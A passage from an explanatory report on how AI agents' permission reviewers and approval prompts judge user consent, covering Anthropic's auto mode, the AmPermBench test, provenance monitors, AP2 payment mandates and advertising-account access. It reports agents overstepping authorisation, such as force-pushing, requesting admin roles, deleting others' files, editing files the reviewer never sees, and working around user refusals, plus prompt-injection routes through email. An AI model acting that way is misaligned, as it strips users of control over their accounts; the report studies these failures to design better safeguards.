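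Zhang and colleagues also have to rely on a model to choose the evidence. The model found 86% of the pages that human reviewers marked as relevant. If an answer has no supporting page, the user sees an empty view, which is a useful warning. But users can't tell from the evidence for the agent's answer whether a website the agent never opened had a cheaper apartment.

Listing the agent's assumptions closes part of that gap. Participants in the checklist studies praised these lists and sometimes used them to find errors. A family can easily correct "assumed the family doesn't live in Washington", for example. For the lamp, a list might include "assumed you would take the first offer above $35", a mistake the seller would notice at once in the list but probably never find by reading twenty messages. The researchers wrote their lists by hand, and a model that writes its own may leave out assumptions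 it made implicitly.

### Turning silent errors into visible ones

A failed test shows the user that something is wrong and roughly where to look. Participants in the programming study couldn't finish a task until the tests passed, so they had to deal with visible failures. These failures may also have made them more careful for a while. When a silent defect came directly after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, however, and across all the tasks participants did no better after a visible failure than before one (40% and 39%). If a failure does make people more careful, the effect is brief, so designers can't rely on earlier failures to keep users alert.

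Showing users each error when it happens is more practical, and the log often already contains the information needed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that in 72% of failed runs, something earlier in the log contradicted the error. No agent acted on the contradiction in 88% of those cases, or about 63% of all failed runs. Software that showed users the contradiction, such as a cart with two items beside a log that lists three, would save them from having to find it. However, the researchers knew which runs had failed. Without that information, a program checking for contradictions during a task would also raise false alarms.

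Some gaps can be detected without judgement. Smyth and colleagues worked out which files an agent had read by comparing its tool results with the contents of the folder, without asking a model. A product could count files in the same way and print the result above the agent's report, where the agent can't change it. A reviewer would then see "31 of 40 files opened" next to a claim of a full review. The lamp seller would see that two buyers had written and only one had received a reply.

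## Can software tell what the user has authorised?

When users press "allow", they judge that an action is safe enough and consent to it. An automated reviewer can judge danger roughly as a person would, because deleting a live database is dangerous whoever asks for it. But it can't consent for the user, so it can only look for signs that the user has already consented. Those signs differ between users, because a deletion that one user wanted may go beyond what another authorised.

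### Mistaking a remark for permission

In most of the misses Anthropic examined when it tested auto mode in March, the reviewer identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. In one, the user had told Claude to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to shared code). Claude then tried a force-push, which can overwrite the code's earlier history, although the user hadn't mentioned overwriting anything. In another, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the reviewer treated that approval as covering the new one.

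The reviewer finds a real remark, which Anthropic calls "approval-shaped evidence", but doesn't check whether it extends to everything the action would affect. The reviewer missed about nine of the 52 real cases of overreach in the test, so if Anthropic examined those misses, "most" may mean only five or six.

The reviewer compares an action with the blocking rules, then with a list of exceptions, and considers the user's intent last. A wrong conclusion about consent can therefore override a correct one about danger. This can happen even though the reviewer's instructions are strict enough that "can we fix this?" counts as a question and not an order.

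Anthropic tried rewording the instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits. It doesn't specify the drawbacks, though they probably include false blocks. Someone who asks an agent to publish a new version of a website expects it to take many steps they haven't named. A reviewer that required explicit consent for each step would bring back the interruptions it was meant to remove.

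The reviewer can more easily judge whether an action is authorised when the request states a limit. In one incident at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked the attempt because the role was much broader than the request. The user had written "read-only" and the command showed what the role would grant, so the reviewer could compare the two.

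What the user authorised can also become unclear when one agent delegates work to another. The sub-agent receives the main agent's instruction where a user's message would normally be, so everything in the instruction looks authorised. Auto mode therefore reviews the instruction at the handover, when it can still distinguish the agent's choices from the user's request.

### "Sort out my subscriptions"

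Suppose a user tells an agent, "sort out my subscriptions, I'm paying for too much". The agent finds two music services, a newspaper and a cloud storage plan that the user hasn't opened for a year. It asks whether to cancel one of the music services, and the user says yes. It then tries to cancel the storage plan, which holds ten years of family photographs.

A reviewer should easily recognise this as risky, because the storage company may delete the photographs. But it also finds plenty of evidence of consent, since the user asked for something to be done about the subscriptions, complained about the cost and approved a cancellation a minute earlier.

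None of this shows that the user authorised losing the photographs. "Sort out" could mean making a list, moving to cheaper plans or cancelling whatever the user doesn't need. The complaint makes cancellation a more likely meaning but doesn't identify which services to cancel. The user agreed to lose one music service while keeping another, but that is a poor guide to whether they would accept losing their only copy of something.

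More precise wording would help, but it could still authorise actions the user doesn't want. If the user had said "cancel anything I haven't opened since January", the agent would have cancelled the storage plan, following the instruction exactly but horrifying the user.

### What the user said and what the user wanted

Researchers who measure overreach have to choose a standard for what a user has authorised. *OverAct* (2026) uses the user's literal words. If someone asks a banking agent to "check my balance", the agent may use only the tools the request entails. Reading the transaction history would count as overreach, even though some users would welcome it. The paper distinguishes this standard from what a given user would want, and doesn't claim that all the overreach it counts is unwelcome or harmful.

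*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) uses a looser standard, based on what a reasonable user would understand themselves to have authorised. It calls this the "effective mandate". Its grading instructions also cover whether the action was strictly necessary for the task, and treat crossing a stated limit as worse than crossing an unstated expectation. An agent that reads a few transactions to explain a low balance might pass this test but fail the literal one. Miss rates from studies with different standards are therefore hard to compare.

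People and software can also apply the same standard differently. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), an AI judge reviewed agents' actions afterwards, using a full record. A human agreed with 97% of its judgements about overreach in a validation sample. Where they disagreed, the judge had treated information from the context as within the scope of the request, while the human read the request more narrowly. Anthropic's reviewer made the same kind of mistake as the judge. But 97% agreement suggests that most cases are clear, at least to a judge with a full record.

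An agent is much less likely to overstep its limits when it is told what they are. *Overeager Coding Agents* tested Claude Code on pairs of harmless tasks that were identical except that one version stated what the user had consented to. Claude Code went beyond the request in 17.1% of cases without that statement and in none with it. The test measured the behaviour of an agent, not a reviewer, but both have to work out what the user has authorised. The researchers point out that users rarely list what is off-limits, so a test that includes such a list will make an agent look safer than it is in ordinary use.

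### AmPermBench

AmPermBench, which Ji and colleagues built from 128 requests, is the most direct test of a reviewer's judgement about consent. Each request asks Claude Code to do one of four maintenance tasks: cancel computing jobs, delete stored files, delete code branches or restart faulty services. The user's general aim is always clear, but the right targets are hard for the agent to identify because similar ones nearby belong to other people or projects.

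The requests vary in three ways. The wording runs from an explicit command, such as "cancel the stale job job-dev-4812-a", to a hint that the job "could use attention". The target runs from a single named item to a broad group, such as every ticket whose number starts with 48. The system is either a low-impact test system or a live one. For every request, the researchers listed in advance which items the agent was allowed to touch, based on the ticket number, the owner and the system.

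The test took place in April 2026 and covered one product, Claude Code's auto mode running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something.

| Job | Unauthorised actions that ran | Authorised actions that auto mode blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel computing jobs | 17 of 32 | 6 of 57 |
| Delete stored files | 78 of 84 | 1 of 4 |
| Delete code branches | 17 of 22 | 2 of 10 |
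| Restart faulty services | 3 of 4 | 13 of 40 |
| All | 115 of 142 (81%) | 22 of 111 (20%) |

Of the 115 misses, 51 were file edits, which auto mode doesn't send to the reviewer. In the test environment, for example, a file in the project folder listed the stored items, and an agent that couldn't find the proper command edited the list instead. Some real systems keep their records this way, but an agent can't cancel most subscriptions by editing a file.

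The other 64 misses were errors by the reviewer itself. It blocked 27 of the 91 unauthorised actions it examined (30%) and 22 of the 69 authorised ones (32%). It was therefore about as likely to block an action whether or not the user had authorised it.

Auto mode's reviewer was stricter where actions could do more harm, blocking about 11% of all actions on the low-impact system and 29% on the live one. It let through 75% of unauthorised actions on the live system, compared with 88% on the low-impact one, but the share of authorised actions it blocked rose from 9% to 35%. A reviewer that could tell what the user had authorised would have become stricter mainly with unauthorised actions.

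Auto mode also seemed to respond more to how much an action would affect than to whose property it was. It missed 94% of unauthorised actions when the request named a single target, compared with 78% when the request covered a broad group. Ji and colleagues suggest that deleting many branches at once looks alarming, while deleting one branch that belongs to a colleague looks routine. Part of the difference arose because the mix of jobs varied with the breadth of the request, and the trend was weaker within each job. If their explanation is right, a reviewer would be more likely to stop an agent from cancelling five subscriptions than from cancelling the wrong one.

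Auto mode missed 81% of unauthorised actions after the most explicit requests and 88% after the vaguest, with no steady trend in between, so vague wording doesn't seem to be the main problem. Even if a user names a job exactly, the reviewer has to detect that the agent's command targets a different one. When the request gives only a ticket number or a range, the reviewer also needs information on which jobs belong to the user. That information is usually in the tool results, which Anthropic withholds from the reviewer to protect it from prompt injection.

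### How far to trust the miss rates

Ji and colleagues designed the requests to be hard, and they stress that their overall miss rate of 81% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, which came from real work. They ran each request only once. A Claude model labelled the actions, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. Reversing the six disputed labels would lower the overall miss rate only to 79.6%.

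The count of false blocks is less reliable. When auto mode blocked a command to restart several services, the agent often tried again with one service at a time, and each new block added to the total. The researchers also use a looser standard for consent than Anthropic does. They treat "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention" as permission to cancel that job. Anthropic instructs its reviewer to be more cautious with remarks like this, so a block that counts as an error in the test may be what Anthropic intended.

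Auto mode only slightly raised the share of requests that the agent completed safely, from 29.7% with no permission checks to 32.8%. The rate improved only for restarting services, where it rose from 44% to 59%. It stayed the same for computing jobs and code branches, and fell from 22% to 19% for stored files.

Anthropic doesn't mention AmPermBench in its August announcement, and the test covers no other company's reviewer. In the announcement, Anthropic describes later changes that give auto mode's reviewer more facts, such as whether code is about to go to a public or private destination. Adding information about who owns a job or branch would be a similar change and would directly address many of the misses. The gap for file edits remained in version 2.1.288 of Claude Code, which Wu and colleagues tested later in the year.

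### Within the permission but beyond the request

Software practitioners describe the same problem from the user's side. *Let the Agent Do It?* examines what makes someone grant or refuse a request. It draws on interviews with 18 people between June and August 2026 and a later survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

| Response | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| More willing to grant read-only access | 98% |
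| More willing if the agent works in an isolated environment | 82% |
| More willing if the access has clear limits | 81% |
| Less willing if the request doesn't match the task | 67% |
| Would never grant access to sensitive data | 62% |
| Would never grant access to email or other personal information | 59% |

An automated reviewer can apply most of these considerations without knowing the user, because it can check the system to see whether access is read-only, isolated or limited. But whether a request matches the task depends on what the user had in mind, and the interviewees' agents failed on this point.

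One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Another found that an agent with full permission sometimes created extra files and edited the project's introductory document. Both agents stayed within their permissions. The users had granted access broad enough for the work and assumed that the agent would use only what it needed, much as the Toronto seller expected Muse to use its messaging permission only for questions about the keyboard.

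Refusals can be as ambiguous as approvals. A third interviewee turned down several requests from Codex while fixing a fault. Codex eventually stopped asking and carried on with a different approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether that approach respected the refusals. Companies want agents to look for alternatives after a refusal, since otherwise one "no" would end the task. But "no" might mean "don't use that command" or "don't do this at all". An agent refused permission to cancel the storage plan could technically obey by switching it to a free plan too small for the photographs.

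The study recommends letting users specify whether they are rejecting a single action or a whole approach. Their choice would also show an automated reviewer what the refusal was meant to rule out.

These accounts can't show how often agents do more than they should. After a trial run, the researchers dropped a survey question about unexpected behaviour because its fixed answers were too restrictive. The participants were volunteers, many recruited through the researchers' own contacts and social media, and people with a bad experience may have been keener to take part.

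### Harmless steps that add up

A reviewer can also make a mistake when each step, on its own, is within the user's permission. In the invoice example from Hossain and colleagues, copying the invoices into a file was harmless while the file stayed on the user's computer, and sending the auditor a report was part of the task. Together these steps would give the auditor the full invoices, but the user had allowed only summary totals.

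To catch this, software has to remember where the contents of a file came from. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records the agent's actual tool calls and ignores its descriptions of them. When the agent writes a new file z after reading inputs x₁ to xₖ, the monitor applies this rule:

history(z) ⊇ history(x₁) ∪ … ∪ history(xₖ)

The new file inherits the history of everything that may have gone into it. This rule is deliberately cautious, since an invoice the agent read counts even if the agent copied nothing from it. Before the agent sends the file, the monitor compares the file's history with the user's restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". It returns "unknown" when part of the record is missing, so that an incomplete history isn't treated as "allowed".

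The researchers tested the monitor on 120 violations and 120 harmless actions. It caught 107 of the violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It also raised five false alerts. When they removed parts of the monitor, it did much worse on the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps:

| Version of the monitor | Caught, out of 80 | False alerts, out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 69 | 5 |
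| Without links between files and their sources | 48 | 6 |
| Without the user's restriction | 30 | 15 |
| Without a memory of earlier steps | 16 | 3 |
| With part of the record missing | 51 | 8 |

Removing the user's restriction tripled the number of false alerts and cut the number of correct detections by more than half. General knowledge about which data is sensitive was a poor substitute for knowing what the user had ruled out.

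They also used the monitor as an approval gate for two small AI models. In 120 runs with an attack, unauthorised actions fell from 52 to six for one model and from 58 to seven for the other. Each model completed four fewer of 120 harmless tasks. The tests used many variations of 24 attack scenarios, and in most of them the monitor had a complete record of the agent's actions. A real agent may use services that don't report everything. When part of the record was missing and the gate blocked every "unknown", harmless completions fell to 77%.

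Hossain and colleagues propose a prompt that uses facts from the monitor to state the consequence of an action. The prompt first quotes the user's restriction word for word, then lists the exact file and recipient. Below these, a sentence explains that sending the attachment would give the auditor the raw invoice rows it contains. The user can open the recorded steps behind that sentence. The prompt never calls the action a violation, so the user still has to decide whether it falls within what they agreed to.

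In their experiment, volunteers caught more harmful actions with this prompt than with a log of the same facts, although the difference could be due to chance. A wrong summary could also do harm, because people may trust it. The researchers want a further study to test whether people notice deliberately false summaries.

This approach works best when the user has stated a restriction, such as "summary totals only". For the storage plan, a monitor could record that the plan holds the only copy of the photographs, but it would have no restriction to check this against.

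### Referring unclear cases to the user

Defenders of automated review can concede that software is poor at reading consent, because the reviewer can ask instead of guessing. According to Anthropic, Claude may ask the user for approval after auto mode blocks an action, and repeated blocks bring back manual approval. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending "unknown" results to a person and stating what evidence is missing. Ji and colleagues suggest asking for confirmation of risky actions that the user may have authorised, instead of refusing them outright.

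In Yan's automated group, the model correctly referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, but they still approved them 46.1% of the time. Excluding the call to the airport, which almost everyone wanted, they approved 40%.

Seven of every ten prompts these participants saw concerned overreach, so rarity can't explain why they approved it. They approved slightly more of it than people who had to decide on every action (40.3%), so the model's selection apparently didn't make them more cautious. The prompts gave them little reason to be cautious, because they described each action neutrally, in the same words that the other groups saw, and didn't mention that the model had flagged it as doubtful.

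These approvals are arguably not failures when they are for small purchases that the prompt describes fully. Users are entitled to change their minds, and a user who says yes to a $25 lounge pass has now authorised it. The argument is weaker for reading private messages, which 43% of the automated group approved, because a user can't easily judge what the agent will find there or do with it.

Referral also depends on the reviewer detecting its own uncertainty. In the misses that Anthropic describes, the reviewer classified the action as already authorised, so uncertainty would not have triggered a referral. If a reviewer recognised 83% of overreach, as auto mode did in Anthropic's March test, and referred all of it to people who refused 54%, as Yan's automated group did, about 45% of overreach would be stopped. Blocking those actions and letting the user reverse a block would stop more, because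 the block would stand if the user did nothing.

When the agent refers a decision to the user, it could also ask about consent more directly. For the storage plan, it could quote "sort out my subscriptions", warn that cancelling may delete the photographs, and ask whether the user meant to include this plan. Yan's experiment didn't include a prompt like that. The agent could also ask whether "sort out" includes cancelling anything at the start of the task, when the user has only one question to answer and no actions are waiting to run.

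## Does evidence from coding apply to purchases, messages and advertising accounts?

Most measurements of approval gates come from people writing software. The 97% approval rate, the experiment with 1,053 paid testers and the published error rates of auto mode and Auto-review all describe coding agents. How far these results apply to other accounts depends on whether the user can undo an action, who else it affects, whether a test can confirm the result is right, and whether anyone has written down what the agent may do.

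| | Editing code in a project | Buying something | Sending a message | Changing an ad campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the user undo it? | Usually | Often, if the seller takes returns | No, once someone has read it | The setting, but not the spending |
| Who else does it affect? | Colleagues, usually after a review | The seller | The recipient and anyone it mentions | People who see the ads, and an agency's clients |
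| Can a test show it was right? | Partly, within minutes | For price and quantity, but not for taste | Hardly ever | Only once sales data arrive |
| Is there a written policy? | Often | At work, but seldom at home | Seldom | Often a budget, less often anything more |

Coding mistakes are easy to catch and undo mainly because programmers have set up safeguards. Version control keeps earlier copies, colleagues review changes before they join the shared project, and automated tests run quickly. Auto mode relies on these safeguards when it allows file edits without review. Some coding actions lack them, however. Deleting a live database is more like sending an email than editing a file, so results for destructive commands should apply to purchases, messages and advertising accounts better than averages across all coding work do.

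An automated reviewer depends most on its written policy. Anthropic could write more than twenty default rules for coding because programmers broadly agree on matters such as not posting an access key on a public website. People have no comparable agreement about which relatives may be told about a hospital appointment.

### Purchases

Software can check much of a purchase, because the order includes the price, quantity and delivery address, and enforcing a spending cap takes no judgement. Software is much worse at telling whether a pair of shoes is the one the user wanted, so the user depends on being able to return them.

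Link's cover for Muse's purchases has limits. PPC Land, a trade publication on online marketing, found that Link's help page listed up to £250 per claim for free returns, £500 for damage, loss or theft, £500 for price drops and £1,000 under a refund guarantee. Those limits may not have applied to Muse's first users, who were all in the United States. The cover also applies only to eligible purchases, so a user whose agent booked a holiday for the wrong week might not be covered.

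A shop can't easily tell whether a customer authorised an agent's order. According to PPC Land, the entrepreneur Juozas Kaziukėnas inspected Muse's code and found three ways of checking out. Two exchange structured data with Shopify or Stripe. The third drives a web browser and types card details into the shop's ordinary form, which can look to the shop like a spam bot. All three show the user an "allow" or "deny" prompt first, but the shop has to trust Meta that this happened. Shopify's policy requires agents that buy on someone's behalf to include human review.

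AP2, a payment protocol that Google introduced in 2025, is meant to give the shop proof of the user's approval. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two signed documents. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent is buying, and the Payment Mandate covers the payment. What the user approves depends on whether they are present for the purchase.

| | User present | User absent |
|---|---|---|
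| The user approves | The exact basket and payment | Limits that a later basket must meet |
| Signature on the final purchase | From the user, or from a trusted agent provider | From the agent, using its own key |
| The shop checks | That this is the approved basket | That the basket is within the limits |

When the user is present, the shop sends the agent a signed record of the basket. The agent passes the details to a "trusted surface", a screen that no AI model may control, where the user sees the purchase and approves it. The mandates contain a hash, a short code computed from the shop's record, so the hash will no longer match if the basket is changed later. The payment provider checks one mandate before releasing the means of payment, and the shop checks the other before completing the order. Both then issue signed receipts.

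This addresses the case where a hijacked agent shows its user a hotel deposit but pays an attacker. It doesn't help when a user approves without reading, because the signature is evidence of what was on the screen, not of whether the user read it.

A purchase made while the user is absent works like a standing permission, except that the shop and the payment provider enforce the limits in ordinary code, so the user doesn't have to rely on the agent's own software. AP2 recommends that the permission expire as soon as the task allows. To stop an agent from approving several baskets on one permission, it also forbids the agent from presenting a second permission until the shop or payment provider has rejected the first. But this rule depends on the agent obeying it, and AP2 elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker, so a payment provider would be wise to also count the baskets approved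 on each permission.

The limits protect users only against what they specify. In an example from an earlier version of AP2, a user asks for "some cool red shoes in my size". The request allows any shop, requires that the shoes be refundable, sets an expiry time and waives the final review of the basket, but it sets no maximum price. Code can check the refund terms and the expiry time, but whether shoes are "cool" is a matter of opinion. Version 0.2 requires anyone who defines a new kind of limit to supply a method for checking it, so that limits can be enforced, while the agent still judges subjective requirements such as "cool".

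AP2 is meant to work inside a shopping protocol such as Google's Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP). In May 2026, Originality.ai scanned more than three million websites and found UCP files on 26, according to PPC Land. Google has extended UCP since then, but at most shops an agent is still more likely to use an ordinary checkout form.

### Messages

Nobody can take back a message once someone has read it. "Undo send" in some email programs only delays sending by a few seconds, so it doesn't help a user who is asleep while the agent works. Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible is therefore a poor guide to an agent whose job is answering email.

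A seller is usually glad to receive an unexpected order, but the recipient of a message may never have agreed to deal with an agent. The recipient may also act on the message, for example by turning down another buyer or by showing up for a pickup, as the buyer in the Toronto sale did. The consequences fall on the recipient rather than the user who answers the prompt, so even a sensible user has too little reason to read carefully.

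Tests are of little use here. A program can confirm the recipient's address and search the text for a bank account number, but it can't tell in advance whether the landlord will take offence.

Messages should be easier to supervise than code in one respect, because anyone can understand an email, but even a programmer may not understand a shell command in a project that is new to them. This may partly explain why the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment caught far more harmful actions than Anthropic's coding testers did, although the volunteers also encountered harmful requests much more often.

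Prompt injection is harder to avoid in email than in coding. In its documentation for connecting agents to its services, Meta advises against letting agents make changes if they process untrusted input. A coding agent can sometimes follow that advice by working only on trusted files, but an email agent has to read what strangers write, so it cannot follow the advice if it can also reply. Approval before sending therefore matters more than it would in a well-isolated coding project, because it may be the only safeguard against a hostile email that gets the agent to reply with the user's private data.

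### Advertising accounts

Advertisers let software change their campaigns before AI agents were available. In Google Ads, an advertiser can choose types of recommendation once, and Google then applies them without asking about each one. According to Google's *About applying recommendations automatically*, the types include adding keywords (the search terms that trigger an ad), widening the audience and changing the bidding strategy. Google doesn't raise budgets this way. The advertiser can review upcoming changes and dismiss any of them.

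Meta has a similar feature called automatic adjustments. Jon Loomer's practitioner's guide, *What are Automatic Adjustments?*, quotes Meta's promise that "Your budget will never be changed". Meta may still alter bids, schedules, placements and the ad itself. A Meta spokesperson told Search Engine Land in 2024 that advertisers have to opt in.

A fixed budget limits the loss, but the advertiser can still get much less for the money. If Google adds broader keywords to a bakery's campaign, the same $100 a day may pay for ads shown to people looking for bread recipes.

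Google's own advertising agent, Ask Advisor, needs approval for each change it suggests, and Google makes the user responsible for checking that the suggestion is accurate. It is not entirely clear whether the agent can make changes itself. On a promotional page, Google promises that Ask Advisor will seek approval before changing an account, but also lists being unable to make account changes as one of its limitations.

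Outside agents reach advertising accounts through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI applications find and call tools. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google Ads MCP server gains 4 write tools, still can't change budgets* that Google's MCP server could only read accounts until 2 November 2026, when an update let agents create ad assets, upload videos and manage labels. Each change needs a dry run and then a confirmation, with a checksum, a code for detecting alterations. This process guards against a final change that differs from the proposed one, but it guards against a bad proposal only if a person reviews it between the two steps. Google turned the new tools on by default while its guide still described the server as read-only, so an agency that had approved a harmless reporting tool could end up with one that edits accounts.

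Meta allows outside agents to do much more. They can create, edit and delete campaigns, according to Levitan and Patel (2026), in *Meta's ads MCP server is now available for developers*. Account owners can let an agent read results but not change budgets, or require approval at first and loosen the rules as they come to trust the agent. An agency can apply one set of rules to all its clients' accounts. Campaigns that agents create start paused until a person turns them on, according to *Meta Ads MCP and CLI*, a guide from mcp.directory, a site that lists such connectors.

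| Route into the account | What it can change | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Google's automatic recommendations | Keywords, audiences, bidding and some ad content, but not budgets | Once, for each type of change |
| Google's Ask Advisor | Changes it has suggested | For each change |
| Google's MCP server | Ad assets, videos and labels, but not campaigns, budgets, bids or keywords | A dry run, then a confirmation |
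| Meta's automatic adjustments | Ad content, placements, bids and schedules, but not budgets | Once, by opting in |
| Meta's MCP server | Whole campaigns, including budgets | Whatever the account's rules require |

Judging by this pattern, both companies are willing to auto-approve changes to how a budget is spent, but they don't let their own automatic features change its size. Labels and reports are the easiest things to leave to an agent, since a mistake in them does little harm and the advertiser can correct it.

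Advertising accounts keep better records than most inboxes. Google's *Review your account history* describes a log of two years of changes, including those made by outside software. The log shows who made each change, and advertisers can filter it by tool. They can reverse most changes within 30 days. According to Meta's *Ads MCP Server*, Meta keeps a comparable history, which agents can also read.

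### A budget raised on a Friday

Suppose an agent raises a campaign's budget from $100 to $1,000 a day at 5 p.m. on a Friday, and the advertiser notices at 9 a.m. on Monday. If the platform spends the budget evenly, the campaign costs an extra $37.50 an hour for 64 hours, or $2,400.

Neither company's automatic feature could make this mistake, because neither raises budgets. Google's MCP server couldn't make it either, but an agent connected to Meta's server could, unless the account's rules prevented it. Meta's ad checks wouldn't catch the mistake, because changes to an ad's content or targeting trigger a review but budget changes don't, according to Meta's *Best Practices*.

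A prompt, a cap and an alert would each have limited the damage differently. This example assumes a cap of $150 a day and an alert sent when a day's spending passes $200, which here would be shortly after 8 p.m. on Friday.

| Check | Extra spending by Monday morning |
|---|---|
| None | $2,400 |
| Prompt, refused or left unanswered | $0 |
| Prompt, approved by mistake | $2,400 |
| Cap of $150 a day | $133 |
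| Alert, acted on at once | $116 |
| Alert, acted on at 10 a.m. on Saturday | $638 |
| Alert, read on Monday | $2,400 |

The prompt prevents either all of the extra cost or none of it. If the advertiser caught the error as rarely as Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, the average extra cost would be about $2,070. It would be about $580 at 76%, the catch rate for the best prompt in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. Neither rate comes from advertising, but they show how much the cost depends on whether the prompt reads "Update campaign settings" or "Raise the daily budget from $100 to $1,000".

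I would choose the cap because it works even when the advertiser is away or distracted. However, a shop planning a weekend sale has to remember to lift it. A prompt that appears only when the agent's spending would exceed the cap would solve most of that problem, and would be rare enough to get some attention.

Alerts help only if someone is free to act on them. Google's *Manage auto-apply recommendations* describes an optional weekly email summary of automatically applied recommendations, but a weekly email is too slow for an error that costs $900 a day.

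On Monday the advertiser can use the change history to restore the $100 budget, but the $2,400 has already been spent on clicks. Some of those clicks may lead to sales, and if they bring in $1,000 of profit, the loss is $1,400. The advertiser can't know this yet, because customers often buy days after they click. *Building an AI agent for ad management* (Newman, 2026) lists this delay, known as conversion lag, as a difficulty, along with noisy alerts and confident mistakes. By contrast, a programmer whose agent breaks something often finds out from a failed test the same afternoon.

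### Who bears the loss

The advertiser would normally owe the full amount, since the platform delivered ads that an authorised connection had ordered. Meta warns that an agent can do anything its permissions allow, even when hidden instructions have misled it. Meta holds both the user and the agent to its terms. The advertiser might recover some of the money from an agency or the agent's developer, depending on their contract.

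British regulators have concentrated on what companies must do. Three of them issued statements within hours of Muse's UK launch on 24 November 2026, according to Faisal's *UK Regulators Put Meta's Muse on Notice on Launch Day* (2026). The ICO, which enforces data protection law, said in its *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) that Meta has to ensure that users "and the wider public" can understand and control how Muse uses their personal data. It also announced that Meta had agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme. The mention of the wider public matters for messages because an approval prompt goes to the owner of the inbox and gives no control to, for example, a friend whose email about an illness the agent has just read.

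The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, held talks with Meta before Muse launched in the UK. Meta revised Muse's terms of use, but the CMA didn't give details of the changes, according to Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026). The Financial Conduct Authority told technology firms to assess whether their agents provide regulated services such as payments. Calling itself a technology provider doesn't exempt a firm, according to The News International's *Meta’s Muse launch in Britain puts AI agents under UK regulatory spotlight* (2026).

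The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) warns businesses that "if an AI agent you use does something illegal, you are responsible". The guidance isn't legally binding, according to the law firm RPC's summary, *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, but the law behind it is. The CMA can order redress and impose fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover without going to court first, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. A shop therefore can't blame its agent for misleading a customer, but a shopper whose own agent bought the wrong shoes has to rely on ordinary contract and payment law.

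For a quarter of a century, American contract law has covered software that makes agreements. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that every state except New York has adopted, allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no person knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. Under the federal E-SIGN Act, a contract can't be denied legal effect solely because software made it, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the person bound by the contract. A user who told an agent to buy printer paper for under $30 would find it hard to disown a $25 order.

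The difficult case is an agent that exceeds its instructions and buys $300 of paper. If a human assistant had placed the order, a court could ask whether the shop reasonably believed that the assistant had authority. But American agency law has traditionally treated a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, which suggests that the user would be bound by the order. The model act lets people escape some mistakes they make when dealing with another party's software, if that software gave them no chance to correct the error. It is doubtful that this would help someone whose own agent made the mistake.

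Payment law gives consumers more protection, but mainly against payments they didn't authorise. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, a transfer from a consumer's bank account is unauthorised if another person started it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit. If the consumer gave that person the card or login, the transfer generally doesn't count as unauthorised unless the consumer had already told the bank that the person no longer had permission. For credit cards, federal law limits the holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but a payment made with apparent authority doesn't count as unauthorised. Neither protection usually covers a purchase the user approved in advance, even if the user regrets it.

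These rules were written with people who borrow cards in mind, and an AI agent isn't a "person" in the usual legal sense. The law hasn't settled whether giving an agent a login counts as giving that login to the company that runs the agent, or what happens when the agent exceeds a limit the user set. Prompt injection is harder still, because the attacker causes the payment but the agent makes it with access the user freely gave. The bank-transfer rules also cover only personal and household accounts, so they wouldn't help an advertiser paying from a business account.

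AP2's signed mandates would improve the evidence in such disputes by showing what the user approved and whether the purchase stayed within that approval. Version 0.2 of AP2 leaves the procedure for resolving disputes to others, so a card network or a court would still have to decide who pays.

### Which coding findings carry over

Approval fatigue probably carries over to agents that ask often, such as one that handles 50 customer messages a day, but not to one that books a train twice a month.

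I also expect automated reviewers to keep mistaking remarks for permission, perhaps more often than in coding. "Sort out my subscriptions" is no clearer than "clean up the PR", and the reviewer has fewer written rules to rely on. Overbroad standing permissions have already caused trouble outside coding, in the Toronto sale.

The rates from coding are not reliable estimates for purchases, messages or advertising accounts. The 13.6% catch rate comes from shell commands, which are harder to understand than an offer of travel insurance. Auto mode's 17% miss rate and 0.4% false block rate depend on rules written for programming and could be higher or lower for email.

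In coding, users can let an agent act and check its work afterwards. This approach carries over only to account work that resembles unfinished code, such as drafting an email, filling a basket or building a paused ad campaign, because the user can easily discard the result. Sending the email, paying for the basket and starting the campaign need a check beforehand.
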